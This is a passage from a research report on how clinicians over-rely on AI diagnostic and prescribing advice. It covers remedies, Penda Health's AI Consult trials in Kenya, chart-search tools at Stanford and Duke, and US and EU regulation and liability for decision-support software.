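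The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it doesn't show how much the reminder helped by itself. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* provides some support for simple warnings. In that study, 175 university students looked for a fictitious disease in images of tissue, and a warning that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to adopt its bias. They were not clinicians, and the task required no medical knowledge.

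Showing probabilities can also make explanations of wrong advice more harmful. Khanna and colleagues showed some students a single recommendation and others the model's top two choices with a probability for each. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and by 6.6 points with probabilities. In one example, the model gave atorvastatin 70% and fenofibrate 30%, then explained at length why statins should come first. The explanation may have removed the doubt that the probabilities were meant to raise.

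The traffic light was instead based on other models' ratings of the advice. This difference may be why it helped, but no trial has compared the two kinds of signal. Khanna and colleagues propose hiding explanations unless the model's confidence is high. They estimated the benefit from their data but did not test the policy with doctors, who might soon learn to read a missing explanation as a warning.

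### Committing to a view first

Another remedy is to have the doctor record her own diagnosis before the software shows its advice. She can then compare the two, and the software can point out a disagreement. In the skin-condition study, people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

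Committing to an answer before seeing the advice does not prevent over-reliance by itself. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues did this, and still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. The students in the prescribing experiment also gave their own view first, and explanations of wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Committing first may reduce over-reliance, but neither study can show by how much, because neither had a group that saw the advice immediately.

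Having to type a diagnosis before seeing each of the model's answers takes time, and doctors may start entering diagnoses without much thought. A hospital could require this step only for decisions where an error would be dangerous.

### Counter-arguments, source links and training

The software could also present evidence against its own advice. In the potassium case, it might add, "The October potassium was 4.3, which would make this antibiotic less risky." This could draw the doctor's attention to the fact most likely to change her mind. None of the trials above tested counter-arguments separately. The closest test was the radiology trial's list of five diagnoses, where radiologists usually followed the first entry when it was wrong. A list doesn't explain why its first entry might be wrong, so a counter-argument might work better. But the model would draw the counter-argument from the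 same record as the advice, so it could not mention the October result if it had never received it.

The evidence that source links reduce over-reliance is much weaker than their popularity suggests, because the CORA study had no comparison group without citations. Chanda and colleagues suggest three measures, all still proposals: software should warn the reader when a search found little, show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and require a check before the physician changes her answer.

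Training is the hardest remedy to judge because everyone in both trials by Qazi's group had received it. The first trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't prevent over-reliance, but it doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, with 60 participants, has the same limitation.

Supervised practice may be more useful than a course. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the trial of misleading explanations with a year-long study of 372 senior students who used AI under experienced clinicians. Students who used AI more went on to report understanding it better, and better understanding was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. These were self-reports, and the study did not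 measure whether students rejected wrong advice. In a pilot exercise, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot and rated how much it had influenced them. A teacher can compare the two rankings to show each student how much the advice changed hers.

Training does have a practical advantage over the other remedies, because it doesn't require an employer to control the software. Most of the German trainees used AI through free apps on their own devices, where an employer can't add a traffic light or require users to make their own diagnosis first.

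## What has been measured in working clinics

Most of the trials described so far used written cases. The most detailed evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya that built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic record.

### What the clinicians saw

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As an officer typed up a visit, the software sent her notes to GPT-4o each time she left one of five fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. The model returned a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe what appeared on her screen:

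| Colour | Meaning | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which she could open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up, which she had to acknowledge before continuing |

An officer who disagreed with a red alert could acknowledge it and carry on. If she changed her decision, the tool checked it again. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the last check in any category was still red.

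This display falls between the single-shot and stepwise designs. It gives a short reason for an alert, but not the steps behind it, and no reason for a green tick. The officer also enters her own decision before the tool comments on it.

Penda chose a fast model over a reasoning model because late advice was hard to act on. In early tests, the tool ran only when the patient left for the lab or pharmacy, and by then the officer had often already explained the plan. The final version responded in under three seconds on average.

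The model read what the officer had entered for the visit. It did not have to find one potassium result among years of records, so Penda's results may not apply to software that does.

### Errors found by reviewers

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups (20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without) add up to 39,579.

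A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error. These are the results for the main study period, which began on 1 March:

| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Fewer errors per 100 visits |
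|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 8.8 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 7.2 |

These figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it. For treatment, the rates were about 49% and 57%.

Reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement on diagnosis was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they didn't know which group a visit came from, so their disagreements would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

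A bigger concern is that the reviewers could judge only the notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Officers with the tool wrote more, with a median of about 600 characters per visit by the end of the study, compared with 490.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

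The study compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, so it can't separate the effect of the display from the effects of the model, the timing or the training. At first, clinicians with the tool left 35% to 40% of visits in red, about the same as the other group, for whom the software ran silently. Penda then made the tool faster, revised its prompts, coached the clinicians and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate in the group with the tool fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

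The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards, although the confidence intervals overlap. Coaching probably helped, but the faster software and the officers' growing experience may have too.

### A trial of patient outcomes

Errors found by reviewers are a process measure, which describes the care patients received rather than outcomes such as recovery. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help said about a week later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data.

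*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 26 June 2026) reports a later, larger test of outcomes, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in made the final judgement.

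Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the group with the tool and 24 to the other.

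The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. Some officers in the control group may also have kept better habits from using AI Consult during the earlier study, which ended four days before this one began.

Fourteen days is also too short to show some benefits, such as preventing a serious illness months later. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find a heart defect in a baby who "would have just gone home." A specialist then confirmed the defect.

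The process measures improved again. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may have been partly grading the model's text. The tool did not clearly improve antibiotic use in patients with fever, malaria prescribing or the treatment of high blood pressure, although some of these patient groups were small.

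The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial.

### What happened to the alerts

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

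The physicians considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers had rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. Many may have corrected one problem and left another. Requiring clinicians to acknowledge a pop-up can't ensure that they follow all of its advice.

The tool's advice also has to reach the clinician. In the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending a breathing assessment and oxygen. The alerts did not display reliably then, and the software did not yet record acknowledgements, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

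Penda's own safety reviews found no case in the 2025 study where the tool's advice caused harm. In the later trial, independent reviewers linked none of the 27 hospitalisations and six deaths to the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Tools for questioning the record

Hospital tools for asking questions about a patient's record find and summarise information. Clinicians usually make the decision without a recommendation from the software.

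Stanford's ChatEHR is a chat window inside the patient record. The user selects the types of data and the period to include, then types a question. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 trained users started 23,000 sessions in the three months after ChatEHR's launch in September 2025. By July 2026, it had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab.

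In a sample of 719 ChatEHR summaries, each contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted it). Half of the summaries had no more than one error of either kind. A manual review during the pilot found that the errors often involved the order of events or numbers such as lab values. The old potassium result would fit this pattern, and a doctor reading a summary without source links would have to search the record to find it. Some users asked Shah and colleagues for citations.

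Duke University's Scout attaches a source link to every claim that opens an "evidence card" with the relevant passage or result. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinical staff complete tasks such as preparing a patient's case for a cancer meeting. Each person did five cases with Scout and five with the record alone. The average time was 6.03 minutes with Scout and 9.67 minutes without it, even though the researchers asked participants to check Scout's work. Physicians who didn't know which tool had been used rated the results produced with Scout no less accurate, complete or relevant. The charts came from real patients, but the tasks were set for the trial and did not affect anyone's care.

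Gao and colleagues also had a language model look for errors in Scout's outputs, using a method similar to Stanford's. People then checked some of the outputs by hand and found that the record supported most of the claims the model had flagged. ChatEHR's measured error rates could therefore be too high as well, though manual checks could also uncover errors that the automated method missed.

Scout has since spread quickly. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over 11 months. Among users with six months of follow-up, 45.9% were still active in the sixth month. The median response took 39.9 seconds, and one in ten took more than two and a half minutes. The researchers did not measure clinical outcomes.

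Duke also removed the option to search a patient's whole history and limited searches to the last two years. Searches of the whole history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for searches of the last 30 days. With the limit, a search could miss a severe drug reaction from five years ago if it isn't recorded in recent notes.

### Time saved and time clinicians think they saved

Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR could save about 50 hours a day, assuming that 100 people each ask three questions and save ten minutes per question. This seems optimistic, because Scout's participants took less than ten minutes to complete a whole task without AI. If each ChatEHR question saved the 3.6 minutes that Scout saved per task, the total would be about 18 hours a day.

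Clinicians' own estimates of the time saved may be unreliable. In another Stanford pilot, a tool called MedAgentBrief emailed 11 hospital doctors draft summaries of their patients' stays, with each statement linked to its source note. The doctors could ignore the drafts, but Stanford University (2026) reports that demand was high. The doctors felt they saved more than ten minutes per discharge summary, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. But epocrates reports that, in the record's logs, median documentation time fell for five of seven doctors, by 2.9 minutes at most, and the change was not statistically significant.

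In their feedback on 100 of these summaries, the doctors identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Source links are little help with omissions, the most common problem, because a missing statement has no link.

*Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a larger trial that is planned or under way at UCLA. The trial randomises 284 physicians to have AI summaries of patients' charts or usual care for 90 days. It will measure how demanding the physicians find their work and how long they spend in patients' records.

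### A diagnostic system under supervision

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* tested AMIE, a language model system that goes further than these record tools. It questioned 100 patients by text chat up to five days before their urgent care appointments and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. A human supervisor watched every chat live and could stop it for predefined safety reasons, but never had to.

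The absence of stops in 100 chats is encouraging but limited evidence of safety, because the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved patients' diagnoses or sped up their recovery.

### Reading time and alert fatigue

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day, and her software shows her reasoning that takes an extra 90 seconds to read for each one. In this invented example, the daily cost is

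20 × 90 seconds = 1,800 seconds = 30 minutes

If the software instead showed a short alert for four of the patients, and she opened the reasoning only for those, she would spend six minutes on it. But she would depend on the software to choose the right four. At Penda, reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red and 20.5% where it was green. The colours were informative, but clinicians still had good reason to question a diagnosis marked green.

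Reading time adds up quickly when a tool runs several times per visit. AI Consult produced seven or eight responses per visit on average. A clinician who spent 90 seconds reading the reasoning for each would need about 11 minutes, the median length of a whole consultation in the randomised trial.

Even short alerts take time to resolve. In the 2025 study, officers with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes attending to each patient, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it, and the gap was widest in visits with many checks. In the later trial, the median consultation was 11 minutes in both groups. The two studies may differ partly because Penda pushed officers to act on alerts in the first, while the trial added no incentives.

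Too many alerts can also cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss alerts without reading them, including the important ones. In early testing at Penda, acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of notes the officer was still writing, which could produce another red alert and repeat the cycle. The tool also flagged so many gaps in patients' histories that Penda had to relax the threshold. Some officers still complained of alert fatigue afterward.

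A short alert with reasoning on request seems preferable when the clinician already has a plan and can check the objection quickly, as with a missing blood pressure reading. The alert should include the fact the objection depends on and its date. In the potassium case, "Avoid: potassium 5.9 (August 2025)" would take two seconds to read.

A clinician has more reason to read the model's full reasoning when the advice surprises her or a mistake could be dangerous, especially if the model has drawn on many parts of a long record. But she may not open it if that takes an extra click. Penda's first version of AI Consult gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

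None of these live studies randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see the reasoning, and a search found no other study that did. Penda could run such a trial fairly easily, because its model already returns the colour, the reason and the suggested action as separate items. Half the officers could see all three, and the other half only the colour and the action, with the same model, timing and training for both groups.

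## What the law asks a clinician to be able to check

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on what it lets a clinician check. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, exempts decision support software that meets four conditions:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
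2. The developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. The developer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The developer intends it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

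Software that does not meet all of these conditions is a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may require clearance or approval before it is sold.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how FDA interprets the statute's conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to the 6 January version. FDA deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions, according to the revision note in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), Innolitics' transcript of the document. The guidance is not binding, so a developer can satisfy the statute in another way.

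### Potassium results, scans and single recommendations

In one of FDA's examples, software that turns a laboratory instrument's signal into a potassium level is a device, but a potassium level already in the record is medical information that exempt software can use. By the same logic, a model that reads a CT scan fails the first condition, while one that reads only the radiologist's report can meet it.

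Repeated results are harder to classify because FDA may treat them as a pattern. Software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's troponin readings is a device, but software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt. FDA acknowledges that single and continuous measurements lie on a continuum. This leaves some doubt about how to classify systems that read long records, where a trend may be the most useful finding.

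FDA also distinguishes a recommendation from a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", which fails the third condition. In its 2022 guidance, FDA expected software to offer a list of options. It now exercises enforcement discretion for software that offers one option, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. As the law firm Covington points out, FDA's reading of the statute has not changed, so Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* overstates the change when it describes such software as non-device.

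One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. But FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". In the potassium case, a system that only told the doctor to avoid the drug might not qualify, because she had more than one reasonable option.

Another example is software that normally lists several diagnoses but gives just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". With a language model, that judgment might depend on the model's own probability estimate. The agent that gave cholecystitis a probability of 0.89 in a patient with no gallbladder could then have shown only that diagnosis when the doctor most needed to see the alternatives.

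### What the doctor needs for an independent review

To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
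- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data

Some of this information can go in the labelling, but the facts about the patient have to be in the output. FDA also wants the most relevant information to come first, with further detail available, to avoid information overload.

In a mammography example from Innolitics' transcript, the software fails only this condition. It lists follow-up options after a mammogram, and the decision is not urgent. FDA still classes it as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the development and validation data, and does not show the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". An exempt system for kidney failure, by contrast, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and whether any expected information was missing.

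Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't meet the requirement, however well its output is explained, because FDA considers the clinician unlikely to have time to review it independently. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke can qualify for enforcement discretion, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. An alert for possible sepsis is also a device, so the sepsis system that Alu and Oluwadare designed would probably be one, even if every source link worked. FDA does not say exactly when a decision becomes time-critical.

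FDA's reason is automation bias, which it expects to increase when a clinician has to act urgently. Cooley objects that FDA supports this with a single 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. Newer medical evidence supports the general concern, but the trial in Pakistan, where physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, suggests that extra time is not enough to prevent that bias.

The guidance does not mention generative AI or language models. It names "AI/ML techniques" once, as an example of a method that a developer might describe. Covington found that the 6 January version did not address AI, although FDA had announced it as focused on AI.

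The general conditions still apply to language models, but some of FDA's expectations are difficult to meet. A developer that builds on a commercial model may be unable to describe the training data because the model's maker has not published the details. The developer could test the finished system on patients like those it is meant for and disclose the results. It is unclear whether FDA would accept this in place of a fuller description of the data.

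### Four outputs

FDA has not ruled on the designs in this report. The following is an analysis of whether each might meet the independent-review condition, assuming the decision is not urgent and the labelling covers the software's purpose and validation.

An answer alone, such as "Avoid trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole", would probably not meet the legal requirement, because it does not show the doctor which facts about the patient the system considered. She could work out the answer herself, but she could not check the basis for the recommendation. A short alert that included the dated potassium result could come much closer to meeting the requirement.

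Written reasoning comes closer to what the law asks because it connects the patient's details to the advice. But in the potassium case, it omits the date and the fact that the system failed to find a newer result. The developer would need to display the date and the limits of the search, which ordinary software could do more reliably than the model.

Source links help the doctor check where each fact came from. They also fit FDA's emphasis on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, which a model that answers from what it learned in training would find harder to meet. But a valid link to the August potassium result would not show the doctor the October one. FDA expects that the inputs will not "omit material information", so a system whose links are all correct could still fall short if its search missed a relevant result.

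A log of typed decisions would give an investigator the most to test, but it might give the treating doctor little that she could use. If it recorded a probability of 0.45 for a blood clot, she still would not know the reasons for suspecting one. The condition concerns the professional who receives the recommendation, so a log that only an engineer can read would not satisfy it. The developer could use the log to show in plain language the relevant results, the options considered and any missing checks.

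An agent that placed orders without waiting for the doctor would have a more basic problem, because it would no longer just be supporting her decision.

### Whether an unfaithful rationale can be the basis

An explanation can be medically sound without reflecting what produced the answer. Neither the statute nor the FDA guidance settles whether such an explanation counts as the "basis" of a recommendation, and one can reasonably argue either way.

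On one reading, the basis means the clinical reasons that support the advice. In the heart attack example, the doctor can confirm the chest pain and the high troponin and decide that they justify the diagnosis. She then relies on her own judgement, which is the purpose of the condition, even if the model took the diagnosis from the referral letter.

On the other reading, the basis is what the software relied on. FDA objected that the mammography software did not show the variables that influenced its recommendations, and it suggested that developers show how their software applied its logic to the patient. Both points support this reading. An explanation that cited the troponin but left out the letter would misidentify what influenced the recommendation.

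The first reading is more convincing when the stated facts are enough to justify the advice. With a drug interaction, for example, a doctor can verify both medicines and the warning without knowing how the model works. The first reading is much weaker for a risk estimate of 23%, because nobody could derive that number from a paragraph about the patient's age and kidney function. The doctor then has to trust the model's calculation, and an unfaithful explanation would give her a false account of it.

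The statute also refers to what the software is intended to do, so a developer's own tests could matter. A company that knew its explanations regularly left out the main influence on the advice would find it harder to claim it intended them for independent review. The company could reduce this problem by describing the explanations as supporting arguments rather than accounts of the model's reasoning.

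### Rules for certified record software

Separate rules apply to federally certified record software. Hospitals and doctors have a financial reason to use certified products because Medicare ties some payments to their use. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme.

ONC's 2024 HTI-1 rule required developers to support "source attributes", a set of facts about each decision support tool. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these include the developer, the funding source, the intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to make this information available to users in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels.

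Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the predictive tools the rule covered in terms broad enough to include those based on language models. But a model card describes a tool in general. A hospital could learn from it that the developer had tested a system only on adults, but not that the system had used an old potassium result for a particular patient.

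ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, ends the source-attribute and risk-management requirements on 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit when it proposed the change.

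TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements. Low use by clinicians is weak evidence that the cards were useless, because the committee that buys the software has reason to read about training data even if a busy doctor has little reason to do so before each prescription.

Developers can still provide the information voluntarily, and hospitals can demand it. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their contracts because many of the removed features will now depend on contract terms. The change does not affect the device exemption, so a developer that wants the exemption must still let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations.

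### The European Union

EU law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, predict or treat disease in individual patients.

In the 2017 *Snitem* case, decided under an older law, the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software, so the same potassium alert could be a device in France but not in the United States.

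Rule 11 of the regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Products in these classes normally need review by an independent assessor, called a notified body. An AI medical device that needs this review is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act of 2024, and both laws then apply to it.

The Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The new date depends on the category:

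| Category | Medical example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Software that triages emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by EU product-safety laws | Device software that recommends a treatment | 2 August 2028 |

A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall into both categories, so its maker should probably plan for the earlier date. The details for devices may still change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly. The Medical Device Regulation already applies.

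Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system's performance. Makers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The article does not require written reasoning, but a log that didn't show which blood results the model received would be of limited use in explaining the potassium mistake.

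Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Hospitals must assign this work to people with suitable training and authority. A stepwise display could help meet these requirements, but so could a short answer with dated results and a clear warning about missing information. An unfaithful explanation could hinder oversight if it led a doctor to misinterpret the output.

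### A stored trace after a patient comes to harm

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused the harm. The rules vary by country and US state, and courts have no settled approach to a model's stored reasoning, so the analysis below applies general principles.

Suppose the doctor in the potassium case accepts the advice and prescribes another antibiotic, which causes a severe reaction. The stored output lists the patient's potassium as 5.9. The patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor had this number in front of her and could have found the current result, 4.3, in seconds. If the model had given only its recommendation, the lawyer would have no false premise to point to, but he could still ask why she followed advice that came without a reason.

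The same trace could help the doctor. It might show that the software presented an old result as current, or that she opened the latest blood test and chose another antibiotic because of the lisinopril. Her lawyer could argue that this choice was reasonable even with a normal potassium result. The trace would not show whether she would have prescribed something different without the advice.

If she had overridden the advice, a short note such as "potassium now 4.3, repeat test in three days" would be valuable evidence of her judgement. A log that recorded only "alert dismissed" would look much worse. This could be unfair, because clinicians in a busy clinic dismiss many alerts and a lawyer can pick out the one that turned out to matter.

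Timestamps also need careful interpretation. If a clinician closed the explanation after four seconds, that suggests she did not read all of it, but she may already have known the relevant facts. If the explanation stayed open for five minutes, she may have been examining the patient instead of reading it.

When a court judges whether a doctor acted reasonably, even an unfaithful explanation from the model is good evidence of what she saw. But it is poor evidence of why the model gave the advice, which could matter in a claim against the developer or the hospital. To establish that, investigators would need the exact inputs and the model version, and ideally they would rerun the case several times. Any hidden reasoning should be stored separately from the text on the doctor's screen, so that nobody assumes she read it.

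A developer might also use the independent-review condition against her, arguing that she had everything she needed to check the advice, so the final mistake was hers. She could answer that the software never retrieved the October result, or that the hospital gave her too little time. Meeting FDA's condition would not by itself decide whether she or the developer had been negligent.

In the EU, stored data may become more important in claims against software makers. The new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and can presume the product defective if the maker refuses. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, because a patient may not sue until years after treatment.

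A hospital's own incident review can use a trace to find a search fault or a badly designed alert without deciding who was legally responsible. After the infant's death at Penda, it remained unclear whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because acknowledgements had not been logged.

Clinicians may be less candid in such reviews if they expect their words to appear in court. US law protects some material that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations, but it does not extend this protection to the original medical record and may not extend it to routine software logs. Before installing a system, a hospital should therefore decide what data it will store, for how long and who can see the data, and tell the clinicians who will use the system.
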